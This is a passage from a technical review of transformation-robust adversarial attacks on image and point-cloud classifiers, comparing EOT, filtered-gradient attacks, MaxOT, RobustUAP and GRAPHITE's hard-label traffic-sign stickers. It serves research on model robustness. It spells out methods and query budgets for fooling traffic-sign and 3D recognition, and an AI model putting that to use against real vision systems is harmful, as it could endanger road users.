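For shifts of at most one pixel the kernel has nine weights. One of their kernels gives larger shifts less weight, and at this size its weights are 1, 2 and 4 sixteenths. The table shows a small patch of a gradient, with each value multiplied by its weight in sixteenths:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 × 1 | 8 × 2 | 4 × 1 |
| Middle | 8 × 2 | −8 × 4 | 0 × 2 |
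| Bottom | 4 × 1 | 8 × 2 | 4 × 1 |

The products add up to 32, and dividing by 16 gives the central pixel a filtered gradient of +2, where its original gradient was −8. PGD uses only the sign, so it now moves this pixel in the same direction as most of its neighbours. The filter would reduce a checkerboard of equal positive and negative values to zero. It therefore suppresses the kind of fine pattern that, according to Kurakin and colleagues, printing and photography destroy.

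The filter is accurate only if the gradient stays where it is while the image moves. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that image classifiers recognise objects wherever they appear, and they check that the loss changes little when they shift images by up to 10 pixels. They did not measure whether the gradient stays in place, and a stable loss is not enough to show that it does. If shifting an image never changed the loss at all, the gradient would move with the image. Moving it back would give g again, and the exact average would be g with no blur. The filter may work mainly because smooth perturbations stay effective under more changes to the image.

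The filter works, at least for its original purpose. A 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel raised one attack's average success rate against eight defended models from 19.7% to 41.1%, with no extra passes through the network. Later attacks still use the filter. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) varies the kernel across the image, because applying the same blur everywhere leaves a texture that is visible in smooth areas.

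### Rotation and scaling

A shift moves every pixel by the same distance, but a rotation moves the corners of a picture much further than the middle, so one fixed kernel can't represent it. Xiang and colleagues therefore convert the gradient to a polar grid, where each row is an angle and each column is a distance from the centre. Rotating the picture by 10° then moves every entry by the same number of rows, so averaging over rotations becomes a convolution again.

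Scaling fits less well. Enlarging a picture by 10% moves a pixel from 50 to 55 pixels from the centre, and another from 140 to 154. These are shifts of 5 and 14 columns, but the method treats them as equal, which is tolerable only for slight changes of scale. (If the columns followed the logarithm of the distance, scaling would be an exact shift.)

The full estimate is

Ĝ = P⁻¹(Λ_q * P(Λ_t * g)),

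where P converts to the polar grid and P⁻¹ converts back. At each step the attacker:

1. makes one pass to get g;
2. blurs g with the translation kernel Λ_t;
3. redraws the result on the polar grid;
4. blurs it with the rotation and scaling kernel Λ_q;
5. converts it back and updates the perturbation.

Only the first of these uses the model. If the filtering takes f seconds, the whole attack takes N × (c + f) seconds, regardless of K.

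Both kernels are 15 × 15, so they reach seven cells in each direction. If the polar grid had 299 rows, to match Inception v3's 299-pixel input, seven rows would span about 8°. Xiang and colleagues test rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 20 pixels, so averaging over the tested range cannot fully explain any success at those extremes.

### The error bound

Let G be the exact mean gradient over the transformations F. Xiang and colleagues bound the error of Ĝ with two assumptions. One is that the gradient is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most c₁ times the distance between two images, including after the attacker moves it back into line. The other is that the transformed image is on average no further than c₂ from the original:

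𝔼‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ c₂

The error from using one gradient for every view is then at most the product:

‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ c₁c₂

PGD depends on the gradient's direction more than its length. If both gradients have a length of at least c₃, the cosine similarity between them is at least

1 − (c₁c₂)² / (2c₃²).

The similarity is at least 0.875 when c₁c₂ is half of c₃, and at least 0.5 when c₁c₂ equals c₃. When c₁c₂ is twice c₃, the bound is −1, which holds for any two directions.

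Xiang and colleagues do not measure any of the three constants, so it is unclear where real attacks fall on this scale. They acknowledge that common networks violate the smoothness condition, but they assume it based on theoretical results about very large networks. The bound also leaves out the error from treating scaling as a fixed shift.

Even so, it helps explain why the method should weaken as the view changes more. Larger movements usually raise c₂, and they raise it quickly if the picture has fine detail. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible. In the paper's tests of kernel size, success on most models levelled off or fell once the kernel was wider than about 15, although wider kernels are supposed to cover larger changes.

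A large change of view can also reveal surfaces hidden in the original view. The gradient from a front view of the turtle is zero for the texture on its back, and blurring spreads values only to nearby pixels. The filter can therefore replace sampling for small movements of flat pictures, but it doesn't simulate shadows, printing errors or perspective.

### The efficiency test

The best version of the attack, AI-DIM, adds the filter to the diversity-input method from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). At each step, with a set probability, that method enlarges the image by a random amount of up to about 10% and pads it with black at a random position. Otherwise it uses the image unchanged, and the step takes one pass in either case.

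Xie and colleagues distinguish their method from EOT because it does not average within a step, but it closely resembles a robust attack with K = 1 and a narrow range of transformations. In their tests, it raised the success rate of perturbations made on Inception v3 against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. When the attack also used momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to the current one, their method raised the rate from 36.6% to 63.9%.

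Xiang and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. EOT ran for 50 steps with 50 samples each, while AI-DIM ran for 10 steps with one pass each. They tested the resulting images under 12 combinations of rotation, scaling and shifting on Inception v3, Inception v4 and an adversarially trained model. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified an image that it classified correctly without the perturbation.

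| Attack | Passes per image | Time for 1,000 images | Attacked model | Inception v4 | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 2,500 | 56,580 s | 77.9% | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| AI-DIM | 10 | 566 s | 94.0% | 87.1% | 69.5% |

EOT took nearly 16 hours and AI-DIM less than 10 minutes. AI-DIM cut the time by a factor of 100 and the number of passes by a factor of 250, so each of its passes took about two and a half times as long. Filtering probably accounts for some of that difference, and EOT's 50 samples may have run more efficiently as a batch.

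The paper's headline gain of 35.5 percentage points is an average over all three models. On the attacked model, the gain was 16.1 points. Most of the average comes from the two models that neither attack had access to, and EOT was not designed to transfer to other models.

### The printed images

Xiang and colleagues also printed all 1,000 perturbed images for each of four attacks and photographed them with the camera in three settings. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on the photographs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. TI-DIM is the diversity-input method with only the translation filter.

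| Camera setting | EOT | Diversity-input method | TI-DIM | AI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation, full size | 24.3% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| 5° rotation, 0.9 scale | 21.6% | 12.7% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 15° rotation, 0.8 scale | 18.0% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The results include no accuracy for clean prints, so we can't tell how many of these errors would have happened without any perturbation. The comparison between attacks is still informative, and with 1,000 images per figure, it is much better supported than those in most physical tests.

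Filtering made almost no difference when the camera faced an unrotated, full-size print. At 15° of rotation, it reduced accuracy from 15.3% to 5.6%, and the translation filter alone achieved about four fifths of that reduction. The polar step contributed only two or three percentage points in the rotated settings, a small gain for the part of the method designed for rotation.

### How weak the EOT baseline was

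EOT came last in all three printed settings, behind a method that uses a random resize and no filter. Its digital results also look too low for an attack with 2,500 passes. On untransformed images, EOT succeeded 82.3% of the time, while ordinary PGD reached 100% in ten steps. A robust attack may succeed slightly less often on untransformed images, but an 18-point gap is large when any wrong answer counts as a success.

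Athalye and colleagues made the same type of classifier choose one particular wrong class in 96.4% of random views, which is a harder task. They used different perturbation limits and a slightly narrower range of rotation, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Rotation hardly affected EOT, whose success rate stayed between 82.1% and 82.5% at every angle from −30° to 30°, so the sampling seems to have worked. Something else limited its success, perhaps too small a step size, but the paper doesn't report enough about the settings to tell. EOT may also have needed far fewer than the fifty samples it used per step, given that Yuan and Zhang used at most eight.

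The paired results with and without the filter are a better guide to what it contributes. These are averages over the same 12 conditions, with the unfiltered figure first:

| Attack | Passes | Attacked model | Inception v4 | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 71.1% → 78.8% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 39.7% → 59.8% |
| PGD | 10 | 57.4% → 83.8% | 32.0% → 70.4% | 19.3% → 52.4% |
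| Momentum | 10 | 81.2% → 90.5% | 65.1% → 82.3% | 40.2% → 65.2% |
| Diversity-input method | 10 | 90.1% → 94.0% | 77.3% → 87.1% | 46.0% → 69.5% |

The filter helped every attack on every model, for almost no extra computation. A single pass with the filter did slightly better on the attacked model than EOT did with 2,500 passes. But momentum without a filter also beat EOT on that model, and the unfiltered diversity-input method beat EOT by 12 points. The filter therefore accounts for about four points of the 16-point gain on the attacked model, and about 12 of the advertised 35.5 points.

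Those four points come almost entirely from shrunken images. At half size, the filter raised the diversity-input method's success on the attacked model from 70.7% to 90.0%. Under rotation alone, it changed success by less than one point at any angle. Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels and wipes out fine patterns, so these results fit the idea that the filter helps by smoothing perturbations. Plain PGD gained about 25 points from the filter at a 30° rotation, but rotating a digital image also blurs it slightly.

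The comparison is good evidence that 2,500 passes were unnecessary for small movements of a flat picture, but not that filtering beats sampling, since the winning attack also samples a random transformation at most steps. A fairer test would give EOT momentum, a tuned step size and perhaps 10 to 100 passes, then run it with and without the filter. Equal budgets have changed rankings before. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the diversity-input method outperformed its many successors under fair settings.

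Random resizing can also make attacks less successful. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured how well perturbations made on one ImageNet model fooled four others. Resizing at every step raised success from 44.0% to 58.6% when they made the perturbations on an ordinary model, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when they used an adversarially trained one. They tentatively suggest that resizing adds a similar bias to the gradient in both cases, but only the ordinary model's gradient is noisy enough for the reduction in variance to make up for that bias. Blurring involves a similar trade-off, and Xiang and colleagues made all their perturbations on ordinary models, so their gains may not extend to attacks on adversarially trained ones.

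### Reusing computation between steps

Filtering reduces the number of passes per step. Hou and colleagues make each pass cheaper by reusing parts of the previous one. A perturbation changes little from one PGD step to the next, especially late in an attack, so many layers of the network receive nearly the same input as before. Their method, Spiking-PGD, measures the relative change in each layer's input:

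‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖

If the change is below a threshold, the method reuses the layer's previous output. This would normally cut off the gradient, because a stored output does not depend on the current input. The method therefore passes the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had just computed the output.

Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did on three image datasets for the same amount of computation, and its advantage was largest when computation was most limited. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it nearly matched the usual accuracy with under 30% of the computation. Hou and colleagues measure computation as the share of operations carried out in full, so running time could fall by less.

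Their main experiments use only standard losses, with no random transformations, so the savings may not carry over to EOT. When each step draws a new angle, the whole image moves, and most layers would receive inputs too different from the previous step's for their outputs to be reused. The method might suit the turtle attack better, because up to 32 of its 40 views stayed the same from one step to the next. If reuse cut the computation for those 32 views to 30%, a step would take the equivalent of about 18 passes instead of 40. The attacker would have to store the layer outputs for all 32 views, and the saving would depend on the texture changing slowly.

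## 3D-printed shapes and point clouds: optimising against the worst transformations

Filtering and reuse reduce the computation needed to estimate the mean loss. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead use more computation at each step to search for the transformations that harm the attack most. Their method, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), beat EOT both in simulation and on 3D-printed objects.

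Their targets are models that recognise objects from point clouds. A point cloud is a list of points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates and often no colour. Laser scanners and the lidar sensors on some cars produce them. The order of the points has no meaning, so PointNet, an early model of this kind, runs the same small network on every point and keeps the highest value of each feature. PointNet++ also groups nearby points to capture local detail, and DGCNN links each point to its neighbours in a graph. Miao and colleagues attacked all three with objects from ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models in 40 categories, such as chairs and pianos.

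Repainting an object has no effect on a model that doesn't use colour, so the attacker has to change the shape. Miao and colleagues start from a mesh, which represents the surface as many small triangles, and move the triangles' corners. At each step they sample 1,024 points from the altered surface, rotate them and run the classifier. The gradient passes back through the rotation and the sampling to the corners. Rotating 1,024 points takes very little computation, so nearly all the computation is in the forward and backward passes.

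The attacker minimises the attack loss plus β times a penalty for visible distortion. The main part of the penalty compares the surface's Gaussian curvature before and after the change. At a vertex of a mesh, the curvature is 2π minus the sum of the angles that meet there, divided by the surrounding area. Curvature is zero on a flat surface and large on a spike, so the penalty discourages the spikes that earlier attacks produced. Computing the penalty doesn't require running the classifier, but tuning β does, because a binary search for a good value takes ten runs of 250 updates each, or 2,500 updates per object.

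### Why MaxOT uses a set of transformations

MaxOT replaces the attack loss with

max_{T\*⊂T} 𝔼_{t∈T\*}[J(t(P), y\*)],

where P is the sampled point cloud, y\* is the target class and T\* is a small set of transformations. An inner search chooses T\* to make the loss high, and the outer optimisation then changes the shape to make it low.

Miao and colleagues use a set of rotations because the loss has many separate peaks as the object turns, and they want the shape to withstand a variety of bad rotations. Any variety comes from the search, which starts in different places and climbs different peaks. The formula alone doesn't guarantee it, because a set's mean loss is highest when the set contains only the single worst rotation, or near copies of it.

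Focusing on the single worst view can give very poor results. Suppose an attacker has two candidate shapes and five viewpoints. The table gives the probability of the target class from each viewpoint. The remaining probability goes to the true class, so the attack succeeds only where the target class is above 0.5.

| Shape | Front | Left | Right | Back | Below | Mean loss | Worst loss | Successful views |
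|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0 of 5 |

Shape A scores better under the mean loss and shape B under the worst-case loss, even though shape B never works. Selecting by worst-case loss gave the better perturbation for the sharp and flat stickers described earlier, but here it loses four good views in exchange for a small improvement in a view that still fails.

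Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe a compromise for a fixed list of K transformations. They give each transformation a weight wᵢ and solve

min_δ max_w Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖²,

where Fᵢ is the attack loss under transformation i and the weights add up to one. Without the last term, all the weight goes to the worst transformation, which they say makes the optimisation unstable. The last term penalises unequal weights. For shape A, the best weights with γ = 10 are about 50% for the view from below and 12% for each of the others. A very large γ gives every view 20%, which is the ordinary mean, and any γ below about 3.8 puts everything on the view from below.

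The attack updates the perturbation and the weights in turn. It needs K passes per step, the same as averaging over the same list, because it never searches for new transformations. On CIFAR-10, with six versions of each image (the original, two flips, a crop and two changes of brightness), the reweighted attack raised the average success rate over four models from 87.8% to 88.8%, and the share of images on which it succeeded for all six versions from 61.4% to 67.1%. Reweighting therefore mainly helps attackers who need every version to work.

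A later paper, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023), treats each of seven transformations as a separate objective. At first this method did worse than the min-max attack because one transformation, a vertical flip, dominated the others. After a correction for this, it beat the min-max attack by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

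### How the inner search works

A fixed list can miss the rotations that matter, so MaxOT looks for them. Write K for the number of harmful rotations wanted and J for the number of search steps spent on each. For every rotation in the set, the attacker:

1. fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far, which predicts the loss at untried rotations and how uncertain each prediction is;
2. picks the starting rotation with the highest expected improvement;
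3. takes J gradient steps that change the rotation to raise the loss;
4. keeps the final rotation and adds the new measurements to the data.

(The published pseudocode has a minus sign in step 3, which would lower the loss, but its comment calls the step gradient ascent.)

Steps 1 and 2 are Bayesian optimisation, and the statistical model is a Gaussian process. If the highest loss found so far is f⁺, the expected improvement at rotation t is

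EI(t) = 𝔼[max(f(t) − f⁺, 0)].

Suppose f⁺, the highest loss found so far, is 2.0. Near a rotation already tried, the model predicts a loss of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In an unexplored region, it predicts 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvements are about 0.008 and 0.20, so the search starts in the unexplored region despite its lower predicted loss. A random start might land where every nearby rotation is harmless to the attack, and the gradient steps would then reach only a low local maximum.

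Defenders use similar searches. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) trains a classifier on harmful viewpoints. It finds a distribution of them for each object, because the classifier would overfit if they varied too little. A fast 3D renderer and a stochastic optimisation strategy reduce the time this takes.

### Results in simulation and in print

Miao and colleagues compared the attacks under rotation. The middle column shows MaxOT with random starting points.

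| Model | EOT | MaxOT, random starts | MaxOT, Bayesian starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.20% | 80.59% | 82.50% |
| PointNet++ | 74.28% | 81.09% | 84.14% |
| DGCNN | 65.72% | 70.25% | 72.40% |

MaxOT gained between 6 and 10 points. Its altered shapes were about as far from the originals as EOT's, so the gain did not come from larger distortions. Bayesian optimisation accounted for about 30% of the gain on each model, and searching from random starts accounted for the rest.

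For the physical test, they printed 50 of the MaxOT objects and the 50 corresponding EOT objects, scanned them and ran PointNet on the scans. The success rates were 80.12% for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT, only two to four points lower than in simulation.

These percentages can't come from one trial on each of the 50 objects, because they would mean 40.06 and 36.18 successes. If every object had the same number of trials, the smallest number that fits both figures after rounding is 33. Miao and colleagues do not explain how they got these figures. They may have drawn many sets of 1,024 points from each scan, or rotated each scan in software.

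Repeated trials on one scan show how reliable that object is, but the experiment covers only 50 objects per method. The gap of nearly eight points amounts to about four objects. Even if MaxOT had won on four objects and lost on none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The simulated results are much stronger evidence that MaxOT helps, and the prints mainly show that the altered shapes survive manufacture.

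The scan was also an easier test than a car's lidar would be. A scanner that records an object closely from all sides gives the classifier nearly the shape the attacker designed. A car's lidar records only the near side of an object, often with few points.

### Is MaxOT more efficient than EOT?

Miao and colleagues call MaxOT more efficient than EOT because it reaches a higher success rate in a few iterations than EOT does in many. Their setup describes the 250 updates of the shape as iterations. If their graph uses the word in the same way, its count leaves out the inner search.

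If the search runs afresh at every update, it takes K × J passes, and updating the shape takes another K. The whole attack then takes

N × K × (J + 1)

passes, compared with N × K for EOT. Miao and colleagues report neither K nor J, nor any running times. With five rotations and ten search steps each, MaxOT would need 55 passes per update, and EOT with five rotations would need five. Over 2,500 updates, that is 137,500 passes against 12,500. MaxOT would have to finish in less than an eleventh as many updates to save any work.

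The graph marks a pair of success rates for each of the three models: 78.47% and 77.90%, 78.64% and 78.48%, and 70.72% and 69.34%. If the lower figure in each pair is EOT after a long run, EOT came within 1.4 points of a short MaxOT run and did two to four points better than in the table above. In that case, part of MaxOT's advantage in the table may come from stopping EOT early.

The comparison shows that MaxOT achieves more per update than EOT, but not that it needs less computation overall. A fairer test would let EOT average 55 rotations per update, or make eleven times as many updates. A third option would be to draw 50 random rotations, run only the forward pass for each and optimise against the five worst. This would take about half the computation of the search in this example, and would show whether gradient steps and Bayesian starts are worth the extra computation.

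### Aiming for a high probability of success

An attacker may only need a perturbation to survive most transformations, not all of them. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) sets this goal for universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. One example is a transparent sticker on a camera lens. The attacker doesn't know which images the camera will take, and the weather or a slight rotation may change the pattern.

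They define success in two stages. First, U(t(δ)) is the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds the transformed pattern t(δ). Then the robust success rate is the probability that this share exceeds a threshold γ:

p = Pₜ[U(t(δ)) > γ].

With γ = 0.6, a robust success rate of 90% means that under nine out of ten random transformations, the pattern still fools the model on more than 60% of images.

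To estimate p, they draw n transformations and count the share that pass. The estimate is within ψ of the true value with probability at least 1 − φ if

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²).

A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires n = 738 draws. Halving the margin raises this to 2,952, while keeping the five-point margin and raising the confidence to 99% requires 1,060. The required number of draws does not depend on how many kinds of transformation the attacker combines.

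Xu and Singh claim this guarantee only for random noise, because they assume that the transformed patterns have a well-defined probability density. The underlying inequality requires only independent draws from a fixed distribution, so a tester can apply it beyond random noise by defining the distribution through the sampling procedure. But the guarantee covers only one estimate of one finished pattern. An attacker who keeps checking and stops at the first passing score will sometimes stop on one that passed by chance, so the reported figure should come from a fresh sample.

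The estimate can't directly guide the optimisation. A tiny change to the pattern usually moves no transformation across the threshold, so the gradient of p is almost always zero. The attack, RobustUAP, therefore still follows the gradient of a mean loss over images and transformations. For each batch of training images, it keeps updating the pattern until the estimated success rate is high enough or it reaches a limit of 40 steps.

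### Results and running time

These are the robust success rates on ImageNet with γ = 0.6. The mean-loss attack uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random transformations, as EOT does. The last column shows the rates when RobustUAP runs only as long as SGD did.

| Changes to the pattern | Standard | Mean loss (SGD) | RobustUAP | RobustUAP, SGD's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% | 72.9% |
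| Shifts up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 86.3% |
| All of these kinds, plus shearing | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% | 72.0% |

For the last row, the standard attack took 37 minutes, SGD 32 and RobustUAP 118. SGD with an ordinary mean loss raised the success rate from zero to 63.1% without taking longer than the standard attack, although the two attacks use different optimisers. RobustUAP reached 86.4% but took nearly four times as long as SGD.

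With equal time, RobustUAP's lead over SGD shrank to three points for rotation and nine for the full mixture. This short-run advantage is uncertain because SGD's results on these two sets had a standard deviation of seven to nine points across repeated runs. The advantage is clearer over a long run, since SGD levelled off at about 65% when Xu and Singh gave it about as much time as a full RobustUAP run.

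The probability target could explain the difference between RobustUAP and SGD, but so could two other features of RobustUAP. It takes repeated signed gradient steps on each batch, and its pseudocode averages over all 738 transformations. No experiment runs SGD with the same steps and sample size to separate these effects.

The attack's running time also seems short. Checking 32 images under 738 transformations takes 23,616 forward passes, or 36 seconds. Even if the gradient steps took no time, the attack could make fewer than 200 such checks in 118 minutes, about three for each batch of its 2,000 training images. Most batches must have passed after very few checks, or the program took shortcuts that the pseudocode omits.

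The threshold also makes the gap look larger. For the full mixture, SGD fooled 64.8% of images on average and RobustUAP 75.3%, a gap of about 10 points. But many of SGD's transformed patterns fooled just under 60% of images, so the robust success rates differ by 23 points with a 60% threshold and by 13 with a 50% threshold. Studies using such a measure should fix the threshold beforehand and also report the average.

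Xu and Singh could not print transparent stickers, but they tested a radio attack on a system that predicts the quality of a wireless channel. The robust pattern reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of the predictions by a median of 4.06 decibels. A standard pattern reduced it by 1.91, hardly more than random noise at 1.84.

### Choosing between the targets

The mean loss suits an attacker or tester for whom every view counts separately, such as someone measuring the share of video frames with an error. It is also a sensible default because it needs no search. An attacker who needs only one success in many views, such as someone faking a road sign, has little reason to take on the extra work of a stronger loss.

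A worst-case loss suits an attack that has to work from every view, such as hiding a stop sign from a car that remembers earlier detections, provided that the range of transformations is realistic. If the range includes a view from which no perturbation could work, the optimiser may weaken the attack from other views while trying to improve that one, as with shape B. Optimising against a set of harmful views or penalising unequal weights reduces this risk. An attack that works under every transformation the search finds may still fail under a worse one that the search missed.

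A probability target fits a requirement such as "works in 90% of expected conditions", and an attack can meet it even if a few views are impossible to fool. But the target depends entirely on which conditions the tester expects. A pattern that Xu and Singh optimised for rotations, shifts and similar changes had a robust success rate of 86.4% under those changes but 37.3% under JPEG compression. Another, optimised on a broad mixture of generic distortions, had rates of 58.3% under the rotations, shifts and similar changes and 73.3% under JPEG compression.

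The probability is most useful as a final measurement, since the optimisation has to use some other loss. For a perturbation on a single object, 738 forward passes take about four seconds if a full pass takes 10 milliseconds. But random draws are poor at finding rare failures. If an attack fails under one transformation in a thousand, 738 draws have a 48% chance of missing every failure. Searching is therefore a better way to find out whether a failure exists, while sampling is better for estimating how common failures are.

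## Traffic-sign attacks without gradients: each transformation costs queries

Xu and Singh could not use their success rate to guide the optimisation, because its gradient is almost always zero. This does not matter to an attacker who has no gradients anyway and can optimise the success rate directly. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) does this for stickers on traffic signs. It assumes hard-label access, meaning the model returns only its top class, without probabilities.

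Testing one candidate sticker under t transformations takes t queries, because the attacker must make t altered images in software and submit each one. Each query returns a single label, rather than the gradient for every pixel that a white-box pass provides.

### Choosing the area, then the colours

The attacker wants a small sticker that works under most transformations:

minimise λ‖M‖₀ − 𝔼ₜ[F(t(x + M·δ)) = y\*]

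F is the model's top label and y\* is the target. The bracket equals one if they match and zero otherwise, so its expectation is the transform-robustness. M is the mask, as in RP2, and ‖M‖₀ counts the pixels it covers. A larger λ favours smaller stickers.

Eykholt and colleagues drew their masks by hand. Feng and colleagues automate this step. They prove that finding the best mask is NP-complete, which means no known method is both fast and exact, so they approximate it in two stages.

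The first stage chooses the area. The attacker pastes a picture of the target sign over the whole of the real one, then cuts pieces away:

1. Remove each 4 × 4 square in turn, measure how far transform-robustness falls, and put the square back.
2. Rank the squares by that fall, and use a binary search to discard as many unimportant ones as possible while transform-robustness stays at 85% or more.
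3. Go through the remaining squares one at a time, removing each for good if this improves the objective and leaves transform-robustness above 65%.

It matters that the attack starts from the full target image. When Feng and colleagues instead added small pieces of the target to a clean sign, nearly every piece scored about 0%, so they could not rank the pieces.

The second stage, called boosting, keeps the mask fixed and changes the colours inside it to raise transform-robustness further.

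With P squares at the start and L left after the binary search, the first stage takes about t × (P + log₂ P + L) queries. Boosting has a budget of 20,000 queries. The average attack took 126,000, so if boosting used its whole budget, choosing the area took about 84% of the queries.

### Why a success rate is easier to improve than a label

Boosting estimates a gradient by trial and error. The attacker nudges the colours by a small amount β in a random direction u and measures the change in transform-robustness (TR):

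ĝ = u × [TR(δ + βu) − TR(δ)] / β

They average this over ten random directions and move the colours accordingly. (The published update subtracts ĝ, which would lower transform-robustness, so the sign is probably a slip.)

With t = 100, TR can take 101 values, and a small nudge usually changes it because some of the 100 images lie close to the model's decision boundary. Suppose a sticker works under 70 of the 100 transformations, one nudge raises this to 74 and another lowers it to 67. The attacker now knows to move towards the first and away from the second, even if the label on the untransformed sign was the same all three times. If the attacker tested each candidate with a single query, TR could only be 0 or 1, and nearly every small nudge would leave the label unchanged and give an estimated gradient of zero.

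Each update takes 1,100 queries, 100 for the current sticker and 100 for each of ten nudged versions, so a budget of 20,000 queries allows only about 18 updates.

The measurements are also noisy. When the true rate is 77%, an estimate from 100 random transformations is typically off by about four percentage points. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 transformations to check how smoothly the rate changes in three stop-sign attacks, and the largest change they saw was 5.6 points for a nudge of length one. With only 100 transformations, sampling error could hide most such changes unless the attacker tests the original and nudged stickers on the same transformations, which cancels much of the error.

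In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) similarly score each candidate universal patch by the share of 50 or 100 sample images whose label it changes. On German traffic signs, they allowed their attack 25,000 queries, while GRAPHITE, adapted to the same task, averaged 54,000. Their attack produced at least twice as many patches with a success rate above 90%. These tests were digital, and the attack did not average over physical transformations.

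### Queries, area and robustness on 1,806 pairs

The main test used GTSRB, a German data set with 43 kinds of traffic sign, which makes 1,806 pairs of true sign and target. The transformations turned the sign by up to 50° either way and varied the distance, cropping, lighting and focus. These are the averages over all pairs:

| Setting | Transformations per test (t) | Transform-robustness | Share of image altered | Queries |
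|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 100 | 77.8% | 16.6% | 126,000 |
| Squares in random order | 100 | 76.4% | 17.2% | 62,100 |
| Minimum queries | 1 | 19.9% | 11.0% | 572 |
| Sticker may extend beyond the sign | 100 | 86.7% | 14.4% | 149,000 |

Ranking the squares takes half of all the queries but adds only 1.4 points of robustness. Cutting the queries further, from 62,100 to 572, loses another 56 points. Feng and colleagues tested part of the range between these two query counts by varying t from 10 to 100 on 90 pairs. More transformations generally gave higher robustness and smaller stickers.

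The attacker can also gain robustness by allowing a larger sticker. Raising the cap on the sticker's size from 2% to 20% of the image increased transform-robustness and saved queries, because the search could stop shrinking the sticker sooner. Raising the minimum transform-robustness in the first stage made the sticker larger and used more queries.

In the minimum-query setting, the attack reportedly succeeded on 92.2% of pairs, with an average of 566 queries. A pair counts as a success if its transform-robustness is above zero, so even a sticker that works under one transformation in a hundred is a success. Average transform-robustness among the successful pairs is about 22%.

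Besides using a different t, this setting departs from the main one by taking the squares in random order and skipping the binary search. Boosting must also have had far fewer than its usual 20,000 queries, and with t = 1 its score again takes only two values, so boosting had little to improve. The stickers are smaller because each had to work in only one view while the attacker was shrinking it.

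The main result has exceptions too. Feng and colleagues report finding attacks on all 1,806 pairs, but three of the 90 pairs they list individually have a transform-robustness of 0%. All three are attacks on triangular signs, where the picture of the target may not fit. In 14 of the 90, the search seems to have removed nothing, so the "sticker" covers the entire sign.

How much 126,000 queries matter depends on where the model runs. GRAPHITE took Tao and colleagues about 12 minutes per pair on their own computers. On a remote service that answered one query per second, the same number of queries would take 35 hours, and the operator might notice them.

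### Why adding EOT to an existing attack did badly

Feng and colleagues first tried to adapt OPT, one of the existing label-only attacks on digital images. For any direction of change, OPT uses a binary search to find how far the image has to move before the classifier assigns the target label. It then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. Unlike the label, this distance can vary smoothly, so the optimiser can work on reducing it without any transformations.

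To add EOT, they counted a candidate as reaching the target only if it did so under at least 80% of the transformations. They ran this version, plain OPT and boosting on 90 pairs, each time using the estimated gradients to decide which pixels to remove:

| Attack | Successful pairs | Transform-robustness | Share of image altered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 90 | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
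| OPT with EOT | 81 | 80.0% | 59% | 1,959,000 |
| Boosting | 81 | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |

The 80% rule reduces the results from all the transformations to a single yes or no, so a candidate that works under 20 of 100 transformations and one that works under 79 both count as failures. The attacker therefore makes the full set of queries at every point of every binary search but discards most of the information they return. If each test used 100 transformations, the attack's 1,959,000 queries covered about 20,000 candidates, while plain OPT could test up to 920,000 with about half as many queries. The optimiser never got far from its starting point, and the finished images plainly show the target sign.

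Boosting alone used few queries and was very robust, but it covered almost the whole image. Once nearly every transformation succeeded, small nudges no longer changed the score, so the estimated gradient fell to zero and the attacker could not rank pixels for removal. GRAPHITE avoids this by choosing the area first, using squares large enough to affect the score.

### The white-box version and a square patch

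Feng and colleagues also built a version for attackers who have access to gradients. It alternates between PGD with EOT and removing the squares that matter least, and it stops when transform-robustness falls below 80%. They compared it with an ordinary square patch, which they optimised separately in the centre and the four corners. With 200 steps and 100 transformations at each of these five positions, optimising the ordinary patch takes 100,000 passes.

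| Attack | Passes | Mean transform-robustness | Pairs above 80% | Mean share of image altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box GRAPHITE | 40,476 | 77.5% | 84 of 90 | 8.8% |
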